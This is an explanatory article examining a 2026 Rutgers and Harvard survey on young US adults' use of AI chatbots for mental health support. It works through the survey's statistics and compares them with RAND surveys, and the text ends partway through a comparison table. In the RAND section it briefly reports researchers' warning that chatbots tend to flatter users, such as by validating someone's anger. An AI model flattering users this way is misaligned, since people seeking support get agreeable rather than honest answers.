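# The November 2026 survey finding that one in three US young adults have used AI chatbots for mental health support

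## What the survey is and the terms needed to read it

Researchers at Rutgers and Harvard surveyed 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24 about using AI chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that write conversational replies, for mental health support. They found that 34% had done so at least once (lifetime use) and 27% had done so in the month before the survey (past-month use).

The figures for lifetime use (34%) and recent use (27%) are easy to confuse. The headline of Neuroscience News' *One in Three Young Adults Turn to AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2026) uses the present tense "turn to", which suggests a habit, but the 34% includes anyone who typed a single anxious question into ChatGPT two years ago and never went back. Wong (2026), in *More than 1 in 3 US young adults report using generative AI*, writes more exactly that 34.1% reported "ever using" chatbots in this way. Still, about four-fifths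 of these lifetime users were recent users. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so for most respondents "ever" covers at most four years. Past-month use matters more for the survey's other main finding, because past-month users more often reported significant symptoms of depression and anxiety.

### The researchers

*JAMA Network Open*, an open-access journal of the American Medical Association, published the study on 30 November 2026. *Треть молодых людей обращались к чат-ботам за психологической поддержкой* (Хусаинов, 2026), a Russian physician's summary, cites the study under a title that begins *Generative AI chatbot use for mental health support* and also mentions young adults' symptoms and help-seeking. "Generative AI" refers to systems that produce new text, images or sound, and "help-seeking" means turning to friends, family or professionals for support with a mental health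 problem.

Jon-Patrick Allem, who has spoken publicly for the study, is an associate professor at the Rutgers School of Public Health in New Jersey. He researches health behaviour, mostly in relation to tobacco. His faculty page, the Rutgers School of Public Health's *Jon-Patrick Allem, PhD, MA (he/him/his)*, lists a doctorate in health behaviour research and postdoctoral training in tobacco regulation, both at the University of Southern California, where he founded a laboratory for analysing social media in 2019. He currently studies how adolescents and young adults come across tobacco marketing. He is also openly an advocate, and works with state and local attorneys on restrictions and penalties for companies whose marketing harms children. His advocacy is relevant to his warnings about chatbots, but it matters less for the survey's percentages, which come from counting respondents' answers.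 In a commentary for the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, summarised in the Rutgers School of Public Health's *Unregulated and Unsafe*, he and colleagues at Harvard and Pittsburgh had already criticised phone apps and AI tools that claim, without testing, to help people cut down on drugs or alcohol.

Alex Russell is an assistant professor of psychiatry at Harvard Medical School. The Recovery Research Institute's *Alex Russell, Ph.D* also lists him as a research scientist at Massachusetts General Hospital, where he studies alcohol problems in people in their late teens and twenties and the role of digital media in those problems. The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, a US government agency, funds that work. According to his University of California, San Francisco profile, *Alex Russell*, much of it uses Twitter and TikTok posts to study how social media affect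 drinking and the search for treatment. He is also developing a chatbot to help young adults drink less.

The two had studied a chatbot together before. In *ChatGPT-4*, Russell, Acuff and colleagues (2024), including Allem, put 64 questions about alcohol use disorder to the then-current version of ChatGPT and graded the replies. They judged 59 of the 64 replies (92.2%) to be fully evidence-based. Only eight (12.5%) referred the person to an outside resource, although all five questions that asked for help "near me" produced a suitable referral. The team concluded that ChatGPT-4 could be a reasonable resource for people looking up alcohol use disorder online, so neither researcher came to the survey simply opposed to chatbots. But grading single answers to factual questions is very different from judging what happens when a distressed person talks to a chatbot for an hour. The low rate of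 unprompted referrals is also relevant to a question in the new survey, whether people who confide in chatbots also reach professional care.

### General-purpose chatbots and chatbots built for treatment

Allem and Russell asked about platforms such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI, where users talk with invented characters. All of them run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Developers then train the models further to hold a conversation. ChatGPT and Gemini are general-purpose chatbots, built to handle any kind of request, from drafting a cover letter to responding to a message about panic attacks. Neuroscience News notes that such chatbots are largely unregulated as medical devices and that their makers did not design them to replace clinical care.

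Developers design a treatment chatbot for a particular condition, decide what a session should cover and whom it suits, and then test it on volunteers. For years most such programs followed scripts. The Recovery Research Institute's *Prompting change* reports that most alcohol counselling chatbots have worked from fixed rules and prepared replies, and that many users dropped out of conversations when they typed something the researchers had not foreseen. A large language model avoids this problem because it can reply to almost anything, but nobody has checked its replies in advance.

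Some newer treatment chatbots also use large language models, so the technology alone does not separate them from ChatGPT. The registry entry for Russell's planned trial, Veeva's *a feasibility and acceptability study of a large language model based chatbot*, describes 20 participants who will each have one short session about their drinking with a chatbot designed for that purpose. Participants must attend in person and name an emergency contact. Unlike people who use ChatGPT on their own, they will be known to researchers who are responsible for following them up, and they will use a program with a defined task. With 20 people and no comparison group, the trial can show whether participants accept the chatbot, but not whether it reduces drinking.

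That person does get an immediate reply. "It can be uncomfortable for young adults to say they need help," Allem said of the survey's findings, and with a chatbot they don't have to say it to anyone they know. 24 Канал's *Молодь дедалі частіше звертається до ШІ замість психологів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, states that among respondents who had used one for support, 58.4% cited its constant availability, 49.6% felt less judged than they would by people, and 35.9% cited its lower cost compared with therapy. Researchers on an earlier survey gave Brown University School of Public Health (2025) a similar explanation, citing low cost, immediacy and "perceived privacy". "Perceived" is accurate because the company behind a chatbot can often store what a user types, and it does not owe that user the professional confidentiality that a therapist owes a patient.

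Professional care is also hard to get. Brown University School of Public Health cites figures showing that nearly one in five US adolescents had a major depressive episode in the past year, and 40% received no mental health care. These figures cover adolescents, so they are only a rough guide to people aged 18 to 24. *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Powell, 2026) reports a survey researcher's view that chatbots may help fill the gap left by a shortage of clinicians, if their advice is sound.

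### Reading the statistics

Allem and Russell's study is a cross-sectional survey, meaning that each person answered it once. This design is suited to measuring how common something is. It can also show which characteristics tend to occur together, but not which of two things came first. The results also depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Хусаинов raises this limitation, and it matters more when the subject is as private as mental health.

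Any sample differs somewhat from the population behind it, and a 95% confidence interval expresses how large that chance difference might be. If researchers drew many samples in the same way and worked out an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For a percentage from a simple random sample, the usual approximation is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the proportion in the sample and n the number of people. With p = 0.341 and n = 1,500, the interval runs from about 31.7% to 36.5%. This is a textbook calculation, and an interval that allows for how the researchers recruited and weighted their sample could be wider. Nor does any such interval correct for a lopsided sample. If keen users of technology are readier than others to fill in surveys, the estimate will be too high, and recruiting more people in the same way will only narrow the interval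 around the wrong number.

Surveys generally measure symptoms with a screening questionnaire, a short set of scored questions about how a person has felt recently. Two common ones are the PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) for depression and the GAD-7 (Generalized Anxiety Disorder scale) for anxiety. The PHQ-9 lists nine problems, such as poor sleep and loss of interest, and respondents rate how often each has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). The maximum total is 27, and researchers often use 10 as the threshold for symptoms that deserve attention. The GAD-7 works the same way, with seven items and a maximum of 21.

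A person who reaches the threshold "screens positive", which is not the same as being diagnosed. In a group of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a disorder, a questionnaire that correctly classifies 85% of people with the disorder and 85% of people without it would flag 85 of the 100 who have it and 135 of the 900 who don't. Fewer than four in ten of the 220 people who screen positive would have the disorder. In survey reports, phrases such as "clinically significant symptoms" usually refer to a score above a threshold and don't imply that a clinician examined anyone.

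Comparisons between users and non-users mostly come as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not:

odds = p / (1 − p)

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Here p₁ is the proportion with the outcome in one group, such as past-month users, and p₀ is the proportion in the comparison group. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. If the 95% confidence interval around an odds ratio includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference but do not prove there is none.

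Readers often mistake an odds ratio for how many times as likely something is. 24 Канал reports an odds ratio of 2.29 for significant symptoms of depression among past-month users. If 10% of non-users had such symptoms, that ratio would mean about 20% of users did, roughly twice as many. If 30% of non-users had them, it would mean about 50% of users did, only 1.65 times as many. The more common the outcome, the more the odds ratio overstates how the two percentages compare. The same is true when the ratio is reported as a percentage. The University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) reports that, in a study of nearly 100,000 young adults, those who asked AI health questions had "52% greater odds" of screening positive for anxiety. That is an odds ratio of 1.52, which does not mean they were 52% more likely to screen positive.

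The 2.29 is an adjusted odds ratio, which means that the researchers allowed statistically for other measured differences between the groups. The usual method is logistic regression, which expresses the logarithm of the odds as a sum with one term for each factor:

ln(odds) = b₀ + b₁ × (chatbot use) + b₂ × (second factor) + …

The adjusted odds ratio for chatbot use is then e raised to the power b₁. It compares users with non-users who are alike on every other factor in the equation.

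The reason for adjusting is confounding, which occurs when a third factor affects two things and creates a link between them. Loneliness is the third factor in this invented example of 1,000 young adults, 200 of whom are lonely. Half of the lonely group use chatbots for support, and half have symptoms of depression. Among the other 800, one in ten use chatbots for support, and one in ten have symptoms. Within each group, chatbot use and symptoms are unrelated.

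| | Users with symptoms | Users without | Non-users with symptoms | Non-users without | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely (200) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Not lonely (800) | 8 | 72 | 72 | 648 | 1.00 |
| Everyone (1,000) | 58 | 122 | 122 | 698 | 2.72 |

In the combined group, users appear to have nearly three times the odds of depression that non-users have, only because more of them are lonely. Researchers could adjust for loneliness and recover the true odds ratio of 1, but only if they had measured it. An adjusted figure can account only for the factors the survey measured.

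Adjustment does not address reverse causation, in which the supposed effect is really the cause. Here that would mean that depression or anxiety leads people to use chatbots, rather than chatbot use causing the symptoms. 24 Канал reports that the researchers allow for both possibilities, and both could be true of different people, or of the same person at different times. Distinguishing between them would require at least surveying the same people again some months later to see whether the symptoms or the chatbot use came first.

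## How the survey was done and what it found

Neuroscience News calls the study "a new national survey", which describes where the respondents lived but does not establish that they resemble young Americans in general. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (2026), which reports a separate survey of people aged 12 to 21 by the non-profit research organisation RAND, uses the term "nationally representative" in its abstract. Researchers use that term when they have drawn or weighted a sample to match the population. Allem used more modest wording, introducing the finding about symptoms with "Among our participants".

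### What respondents answered

According to Хусаинов, respondents said whether they had used ChatGPT, Gemini, Character.AI or other chatbots to get advice or support with mental health difficulties. A student who uses ChatGPT every day, but only for coursework, therefore counts as a non-user.

RAND worded its question differently, asking about advice or help "when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed" (*Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots*, 2026). Someone who had asked a chatbot how to calm down before a driving test would probably say yes to that question but might well say no to one about mental health.

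Of the 1,500 people surveyed, about 512 (34.1%) had ever used a chatbot for mental health support, and about 405 (27%) had done so in the past month. About 107 were therefore lapsed users, and about 988 had never tried it. These counts will be slightly off if the researchers weighted their percentages. The findings on symptoms and help-seeking all concern the 405 past-month users. Allem compares them with "someone who did not use a chatbot", which could mean the 988 who had never done so or all 1,095 who had not in the past month. About one in ten of the larger group were lapsed users. If lapsed users resemble current ones, including them would slightly understate the difference between current users and people who had never used a chatbot for support.

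Europa Press' *Los chatbots de IA podrían cambiar la forma en que los adultos* (2026), a Spanish news agency's version of the university's release, states that the researchers wanted to assess how often young people used these tools. However, the results it gives separate people only by whether they had used a chatbot, ever or in the past month. Libertad Digital's *El peligro de usar ChatGPT como psicólogo* (2026) presents this as a finding about people who used chatbots more regularly ("con mayor asiduidad"), but the release contains no such finding. It would be a stronger result, since a link that grows with the amount of use is harder to put down to chance.

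The results also divide respondents into those who had "significant" symptoms of depression or anxiety and those who did not. Someone barely over the threshold counts the same as someone who can hardly get out of bed, so the results show how many people had such symptoms but not how severe the symptoms were.

The researchers also asked about three sources of human help: friends, family and mental health professionals. Хусаинов describes the professionals as psychologists, psychotherapists and psychiatrists. That list leaves some people hard to classify, such as a family doctor who prescribes antidepressants or a college counsellor. If respondents classified them differently, the figure for professional help will reflect those choices as well as real differences in care.

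### Missing details of the method

Neither the university's release nor the press reports include where the sample came from, when people took the survey, or whether the researchers weighted the answers. They also leave out which questionnaires and cut-offs the researchers used for symptoms, what period the questions about help from people covered, and which variables the researchers adjusted for.

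How the sample was recruited matters most for the 34.1% and the 27%. Some survey companies recruit volunteers online and pay them a little for each questionnaire. Others invite people from randomly chosen postal addresses, which costs more but gives people who would never volunteer a chance of being included. A sample of online volunteers is more likely to contain too many keen users of technology. The odds ratios are less affected because they compare people within the same sample, but they would still be off if, for instance, depressed chatbot users were especially keen to take a survey about mental health.

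The survey dates matter because use is rising quickly. In RAND's surveys, it rose from 13.1% to 19.2% in a year, or about half a percentage point a month. If use among 18-to-24-year-olds is growing at a similar rate, a six-month uncertainty about the survey date adds about three points of uncertainty to the 34.1% figure, which is more than its margin of error of 2.4 points either way. The past-month figure may also depend on the season, since many students are most anxious in the weeks before final exams.

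Weighting corrects for groups that are over- or under-represented in a sample. In a hypothetical sample where women made up 65% of respondents, and 40% of women and 23% of men had used a chatbot for support, the unweighted total would be 34%. If the population were split evenly between women and men, weighting would lower that total to about 32%. Weighting also usually makes an estimate less precise. If it reduced the 1,500 answers to the equivalent of 1,000, the 95% interval around 34.1% would widen to about 31% to 37%.

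Without the questionnaires and cut-offs, readers cannot tell how ill a person had to be to count as having significant symptoms. A low threshold would include many people who had just had a bad two weeks, along with those a clinician would want to see. This also makes the survey harder to compare with other research. The University of Florida study of young adults who asked AI health questions reported 46% greater odds of screening positive for depression, an odds ratio of 1.46. That is well below the 2.29 in the Rutgers and Harvard survey. Different thresholds could explain some of the gap, but the studies also measured different uses of AI, health questions in one and emotional support in the other.

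If Allem and Russell measured symptoms with one of the common two-week questionnaires, someone who had turned to a chatbot three weeks earlier, during a crisis that had since passed, would count as a user without symptoms. The period for human help is even less certain. Allem said that users were "more likely to talk to their friends and family about certain mental health issues", which could describe conversations they had already had or ones they expected to have. People may not go on to have the conversations they expect, especially if they would have to tell a parent that they are depressed.

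Finally, the amount of confounding left in the odds ratios depends on which variables the researchers adjusted for. Adjusting for age and sex would remove little of it, while adjusting for loneliness, earlier treatment and income would remove much more. Adjusting for symptoms is particularly important for the results on human help, because people who feel worse have more reason to talk to a friend.

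### The results in percentages

The release gives the direction of each finding but few numbers. The exact ratios come from 24 Канал, which credits an article on Digital Trends, a technology news site. Its comparisons all run in the same direction as those in the release, and both Wong and 24 Канал report 34.1% for lifetime use. Because 24 Канал is the only source for the ratios, they deserve a little more caution than the percentages.

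| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Lifetime use | 34.1% |
| Past-month use | 27% |
| Significant depressive symptoms, past-month users against non-users | Adjusted odds ratio 2.29 |
| Significant anxiety symptoms, same comparison | Adjusted odds ratio 1.88 |
| Turning to friends, same comparison | Odds 50% higher |
| Turning to family, same comparison | Odds 63% higher |
| Turning to professionals, same comparison | No statistically significant link |

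By the textbook formula, the 95% interval around the 27% runs from about 25% to 29%.

Converting an odds ratio (OR) into percentages takes one more number, the share of non-users who have the outcome. With that share written as p₀, the share of users is

p₁ = (OR × p₀) / (1 − p₀ + OR × p₀)

The reports do not include the share of non-users who had significant depressive symptoms. If it were 25%, an odds ratio of 2.29 would mean that about 43% of users had them, which is 1.7 times the share of non-users rather than 2.29 times. Because the odds ratio is adjusted, the 43% is only an approximation for the two groups as a whole.

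It helps to put the same example into people. If all 1,095 respondents who had not used a chatbot in the past month form the comparison group, it looks like this:

| Hypothetical example | Significant depressive symptoms | No significant symptoms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past-month users | 175 | 230 | 405 |
| Everyone else | 274 | 821 | 1,095 |

Even with an odds ratio of 2.29, more than half of the users in this example have no significant depressive symptoms. Of the 449 people with such symptoms, 274 had not used a chatbot for support that month. A parent who learns that their 20-year-old daughter talks to ChatGPT about her feelings has some reason to ask how she is, but not enough to conclude that she is depressed.

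The other ratios convert in the same way. The percentages in the top row below are again hypothetical.

| If this share of non-users has the outcome: | 15% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with depressive symptoms (2.29) | 29% | 43% | 70% |
| Users with anxiety symptoms (1.88) | 25% | 39% | 65% |
| Users who turn to family (1.63) | 22% | 35% | 62% |
| Users who turn to friends (1.50) | 21% | 33% | 60% |

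The right-hand column is probably the most relevant one for friends and family, because talking to a friend about a problem is common. 24 Канал writes that users turned to friends 50% "more often" and were 63% more likely to turn to family. These figures are most likely odds ratios of 1.50 and 1.63 that a journalist put into everyday words, since the researchers reported their other comparisons as odds. If half of non-users turned to friends, an odds ratio of 1.50 would mean that 60% of users did, whereas "50% more often", taken literally, would mean 75%.

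The reports also omit the confidence intervals around these ratios, which can be wide. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* gives an adjusted odds ratio of 1.89, almost the same as the 1.88 for anxiety here, for young people who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health compared with those who had not. The 95% interval for that ratio runs from 1.18 to 3.03, so the true value could be anything from a small increase in the odds to a tripling.

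A rough calculation for the Rutgers and Harvard survey gives narrower intervals. With 405 users, 1,095 non-users and the hypothetical 25% from the example, the interval would run from about 1.8 to 2.9 for the depression ratio of 2.29, and from about 1.5 to 2.4 for the anxiety ratio of 1.88. Adjustment and weighting would probably widen both. The links with depression and anxiety are therefore unlikely to be due to chance in sampling, but there is little basis for saying that the link with depression is stronger. The two ratios are also not separate pieces of evidence, because depression and anxiety often occur in the same people.

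The survey found no statistically significant link between using chatbots and turning to a professional for help, but this does not show that there was no link. Suppose that 20% of users and 20% of non-users had turned to a professional. In groups of this size, the 95% interval around the odds ratio of 1 would run from about 0.75 to 1.33, so the data would be consistent with a true figure for users anywhere from 16% to 25%. Without the actual estimate and its interval, a reader cannot tell whether the researchers found two nearly identical groups or a sizeable difference that fell just short of significance.

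### Why users said they chose chatbots

Among users, 58.4% cited constant availability as a reason, 49.6% cited feeling less judged and 35.9% cited lower cost, according to 24 Канал, the only source that reports these figures. The wording suggests that the percentages refer to all lifetime users, about 512 people. If so, about 299 people cited availability, 254 cited feeling less judged and 184 cited cost, which is 20%, 17% and 12% of the whole sample.

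The three percentages add up to 143.9%, so people could give more than one reason, and at least 8% of users gave both of the first two. Those two could both apply to someone who is awake at two in the morning and wants an answer at once, without waking a friend who will ask awkward questions the next day.

Allem instead emphasizes stigma, the high cost of treatment and limited access to care as factors that may lead young adults to AI. Stigma fits reasonably well with the 49.6%. Cost comes last among the three reported reasons, though this may understate its importance, because a person who has never considered paying for therapy has no price to compare with. Access is the hardest to check, because the 58.4% for "available at any time" includes both people who lack care, such as those on a four-month waiting list, and people who have a good therapist but want help before their next appointment.

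It is unclear whether respondents ticked reasons on a list or wrote their own. With a list, people tick plausible reasons they would not have thought of, and they can't tick one that is missing. Allem calls chatbots "anonymous", for example, but there is no reported figure for users who valued privacy. Nor did the reports include reasons from people who had never used a chatbot for support, many of whom presumably also know that ChatGPT is available all night.

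### What self-report can distort

Memory errors affect the lifetime and past-month figures differently. People could forget a single chatbot conversation from 2024, so lifetime use may be higher than 34.1%. For past-month use, people are more likely to get the date wrong. They might report a conversation from seven weeks ago as being in the past month, because people tend to remember events as more recent than they were, which survey researchers call "telescoping". If one in ten of the 405 past-month users made that mistake, the true past-month figure would be about 24%, and the lifetime figure would not change.

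Embarrassment probably lowers both figures. RAND found that most young people who used chatbots for this kind of help had told nobody about it. Some of them will also hide it from researchers, even though filling in an anonymous form is easier than telling a parent.

Embarrassment can also create a false link between two answers, which is a more serious problem than making a percentage a few points too low. Imagine that 300 of 1,000 people use chatbots for support and 300 have symptoms, with no connection between the two. Half of the 1,000 are candid, and the other half are reserved, admitting to chatbot use only half the time and to symptoms only half the time. The candid people would give most of the yes answers to both questions, and a survey would show an odds ratio of about 1.2 when the true value is 1. If the reserved half denied everything, the ratio would be about 3. Reticence could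 therefore account for part of the 2.29, but it would have to be extreme to account for all of it. The result for professional help is also mild evidence against this explanation, because admitting to therapy takes candour too, and past-month users did not report significantly more of it.

Respondents may also have interpreted the word "support" differently. One may count asking Gemini for tips on falling asleep, while another may think that only talking about depression qualifies. Someone who spends hours with a Character.AI companion may consider it entertainment and answer no, even if those conversations are their main comfort in a bad week. People who already think they have a mental health problem are probably quicker to describe a conversation as mental health support. That would strengthen the measured link with symptoms even if everyone used chatbots in the same way.

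Even people who agree on the meaning differ widely in how often they use chatbots this way. Powers Health's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI chatbots* (2026), a news report on the RAND survey, states that nearly 43% of users sought advice from a chatbot at least monthly, so more than half did so less often. The Rutgers and Harvard figures combine people who asked a single question with people who talk to a chatbot every night.

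This affects the symptom result as well as the percentages. In the hypothetical example, 43% of past-month users had significant depressive symptoms, against 25% of non-users. All users might have had a moderately raised risk, or half might have been occasional users with the same 25% rate as non-users and half nightly users with a 61% rate. In the second case, the odds ratio would be nearly 5 for nightly users and 1 for occasional users. Telling these two situations apart requires results broken down by how often people used a chatbot and for how long.

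## How its 34% compares with other surveys of chatbot use

The 34.1% should not be read as a rise from RAND's earlier figures of 22.2% and 24.1%, because RAND's team surveyed people aged 12 to 21 and asked a different question. 24 Канал presents the three figures as a rising trend among young people, dating the 22.2% to 2024 and the 24.1% to 2025. Both RAND surveys took place in 2025, and the 22.2% comes from only 147 people.

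### RAND's survey of early 2025

For *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025) contacted 2,125 people aged 12 to 21 in February and March 2025, and 1,058 replied. The researchers found the people they contacted through RAND's American Life Panel and Ipsos' KnowledgePanel, which recruit from random samples of US households. The results apply only to English speakers with internet access.

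Psychiatric News Alert's *More Than One in Eight U.S. Youth Use AI Chatbots* (2025) lists the four questions respondents answered: whether they had ever used generative AI; whether they had sought advice or help from it when feeling sad, angry or nervous; how often they did so; and how helpful they found it. The researchers chose everyday words for feelings so that a 12-year-old would understand the main question.

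Overall, 13.1% had sought such advice, which would be about 5.4 million people nationwide. Among those aged 18 to 21, the figure was 22.2%. Of those who had sought it, 65.5% did so at least monthly and 92.7% found it somewhat or very helpful.

The 22.2% represents 32 users among the 147 respondents aged 18 to 21, according to a chart in the same paper, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among Adolescents* (2025). If five of those 32 had answered no, the share would have been about 18%. The researchers advised caution about this age group. The 18-to-21-year-olds were also only 14% of the respondents but 37% of the population that the survey describes, so RAND counted each of their answers about 2.7 times, on average, in the total.

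### RAND's survey of November 2025

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports the follow-up. This time RAND used only its own panel and invited 1,727 people aged 12 to 21, of whom 1,009 (58.4%) replied. Lifetime use had reached 19.2% overall and 24.1% among those aged 18 to 21, and was 25.0% among girls and women of all ages surveyed.

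Most users (57%) said they hardly ever turned to a chatbot for advice, while 26.3% did so monthly, 10.8% weekly and 5.8% daily or almost daily. A quarter called the advice very helpful, two-thirds somewhat helpful and 8.3% not helpful. McBain and colleagues warn that these ratings may partly reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter users. For example, someone who asks whether they were right to be angry with a flatmate may well rate the answer highly because it was the one they wanted.

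The survey also asked users whether they had told anyone, and 63.3% had not. With 184 users in the analysis, that figure has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. A friend had been told by 28.0% of users, and a trusted adult, such as a parent, teacher or physician, by 16.4%. These add up to more than the 36.7% who had told anyone, so at least one user in thirteen had told both. Users might keep quiet because they expect disapproval, and that expectation could be realistic. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) reports that more Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support than think they help.

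RAND's press release compares the 19.2% with the 19.8% of young people who reported receiving counselling from a professional. The paper makes the same comparison but adds that the two measures are not equivalent, because counselling is formal care.

RAND also changed the main question between the two surveys. In early 2025 it asked about "generative AI" and gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Snapchat's My AI as examples. In November it asked about "AI chatbots", added Character.AI and Meta AI to the examples, and added "stressed" to the list of feelings. That last addition could make a large difference, because a student in exam week may not think of herself as sad, angry or nervous but will almost certainly say she is stressed. The paper mentions "slightly different wording", while the press release describes the earlier survey as "similar" and doesn't mention the change.

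### Whether use is rising

Powell's headline described young people's use as "surging", and McBain called the speed of growth "attention-grabbing" in RAND's release, but judging that speed requires the correct date for the earlier survey. The original paper dates it to February and March 2025. Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025) gives the same months, although it quotes a co-author who refers loosely to "late 2025". The later RAND paper mistakenly places the survey in 2024, and AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) repeats the mistake, which is probably also the source of the "2024" in the Ukrainian report.

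The two surveys were therefore eight or nine months apart, although RAND's release gives the gap as a year. Use rose 6.1 percentage points in that time, from 13.1% to 19.2%. That is about 0.7 points a month, compared with 0.5 if the gap had been a full year. AJMC calls the change "a 6.1% increase", but the relative increase was 47%.

Chance in sampling is unlikely to have produced the whole rise. For two separate surveys, the 95% interval for the difference between their percentages is approximately

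(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂)

The difference between 19.2% of 1,009 people and 13.1% of 1,058 is 6.1 percentage points, plus or minus 3.2. Accounting for RAND's weighting of the age groups widens the margin only to about 3.5 points.

But the rise is mostly among teenagers under 18. The raw counts in the two papers, before weighting, are as follows.

| Age | Users, February–March 2025 | Users, November 2025 |
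|---|---|---|
| 12–14 | 27 of 433 (6.2%) | 23 of 229 (10.0%) |
| 15–17 | 53 of 475 (11.2%) | 83 of 448 (18.5%) |
| 18–21 | 32 of 147 (21.8%) | 78 of 315 (24.8%) |

For those aged 18 to 21, the weighted figures rose from 22.2% to 24.1%. The margin of error on that 1.9-point difference is about 8 points either way, so use in this group could have fallen by about six points or risen by about ten. The age group closest to the one Allem and Russell studied therefore provides almost no evidence for or against growth during 2025.

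Part of the overall rise comes from the weights. Children aged 12 to 14 made up 30% of the weighted total (12.3 million people) in the early survey but 20% (8.6 million) in November. A drop of nearly a third in nine months is too large to be a real change in the US population, so the two totals describe populations with different age mixes. Because the youngest group uses chatbots least, giving it less weight raises the overall figure. Applying the early survey's age mix to the November counts lowers the overall figure by about one point, which leaves a rise of around five points.

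Regular use barely changed. Multiplying the share of users by the share of those users who sought advice at least monthly gives the share of all young people who did so:

February–March 2025: 13.1% × 65.5% = 8.6%

November 2025: 19.2% × 42.8% = 8.2%

The 0.4-point difference is well within the margin of error of about 2.4 points. The rise was almost entirely in people who hardly ever used a chatbot this way, from about 4.5% of all respondents to 11%. New users trying it once or twice would produce that pattern. So would adding "stressed" to the question, if it reminded people of a minor episode they would not otherwise have counted.

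Lifetime use is a poor measure of a trend. Someone who once asked ChatGPT about a panic attack always counts as a user, so the figure for any given group of people can only rise, unless some forget their earlier use. It would keep rising for years even if the number of people using chatbots for support each month stayed flat. Asking the same panel every year about their use in the past month would measure the trend better.

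### How much of the gap chance can explain

The same arithmetic applies to the jump in the press reports. The margin is about 2.4 points either way for 34.1% of 1,500 people, and about 6.7 points for 22.2% of 147. The margin on the gap between them is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(2.4² + 6.7²) ≈ 7.1

The gap of 11.9 points could therefore be anywhere from about 5 to 19 points. RAND's November figure allows a firmer comparison because it comes from 322 people aged 18 to 21. Its margin of error is 4.7 points, and the gap between it and 34.1% is 10 points, plus or minus 5.3.

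These calculations ignore weighting, which would widen the margins. But the 11.9-point gap would be compatible with zero only if weighting made both samples no more precise than simple random samples little more than a third their size, so chance alone is a poor explanation. An independent survey also suggests that the 22.2% was not unusually low. Neuroscience News' *Young People Turn to AI for Mental Health Support* reports that 18% of US college students in the 2024–2025 Healthy Minds Study used generative AI for mental health support.

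### What else could explain it

Growth in use is the most obvious explanation for the gap and could account for much of it, but use would have had to rise quickly. If use among young adults had risen from 24.1% in November 2025 at RAND's overall pace of 0.7 points a month, it would have reached 34.1% in about January 2027, after the new study came out. At the pace RAND measured among those aged 18 to 21, the same rise would have taken nearly four years. Both projections are uncertain, because RAND's sample may have understated use in this group by a few points and use may have accelerated in 2026.

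Age probably also explains a few points of the ten-point gap, but not all of it. Allem and Russell included people aged 22 to 24, whom RAND did not survey, and in both RAND surveys use was higher in each older age group. But if use among those aged 18 to 21 had stayed at 24.1%, and each year of age made up an equal part of the new sample, about 47% of those aged 22 to 24 would have had to be users to bring the total to 34.1%. That is nearly double the rate assumed for the younger group. In RAND's November counts, the difference between age groups was much smaller, with use at 18.5% among those aged 15 to 17 and 24.8% among those aged 18 to 21.

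The effect of the wording is harder to guess and may even be in the opposite direction. More people should say yes to RAND's question about ordinary bad feelings than to one about mental health difficulties. But "support" may cover things that "advice or help" does not. Someone who tells a Character.AI companion about a bad day without wanting advice might say yes to the Rutgers and Harvard question and no to RAND's.

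The remaining possible explanation is the choice of sample. If Allem and Russell, unlike RAND, used a panel of online volunteers, it may have included a larger share of keen chatbot users. The two teams' figures differ more for recent use than for lifetime use, which is some evidence for this.

In the new survey, 27% had used a chatbot for support in the past month. RAND did not ask about the past month, but a rough figure can be estimated from its question on frequency. If users aged 18 to 21 sought advice as often as users in general, about 10% of that age group did so at least monthly. If one in six of the less frequent users also sought advice in a given month, the total would be around 13%. The new survey's past-month figure is about twice that estimate, while its lifetime figure is 1.4 times RAND's.

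A sample with too many enthusiasts would produce that pattern, because enthusiasts are more likely both to have tried a chatbot and to have used one recently. A real change in habits during 2026 would produce it too, if people who had once experimented came back more often. The rough estimate also assumes that "at least once a month" accurately describes people's behavior, but respondents may have been guessing.

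All of these explanations could be partly right. Until one team repeats its own survey, a reasonable estimate is that between a quarter and a third of Americans in their late teens and early twenties had tried a chatbot for mental health support by 2026. The lower figure comes from a better-documented sample, and the higher figure is more recent.

### Why estimates run from an eighth to a half

Estimates from other polls vary much more. A poll for George Mason University's College of Public Health surveyed 507 US adults in early December 2025 and found that 53.6% used chatbots to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs (Open Minds, *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*). Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of technology, found that 72% of teenagers had used AI chatbots as "companions", according to McBain, Zhang and colleagues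 (2026) in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*.

The table sets these figures beside a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of chatbot use for any purpose, which the later RAND paper cites.

| Survey | Date | Who answered | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, in McBain and colleagues | February–March 2025 | 1,058 people aged 12–21 | Ever sought advice or help when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% (22.2% at ages 18–21) |
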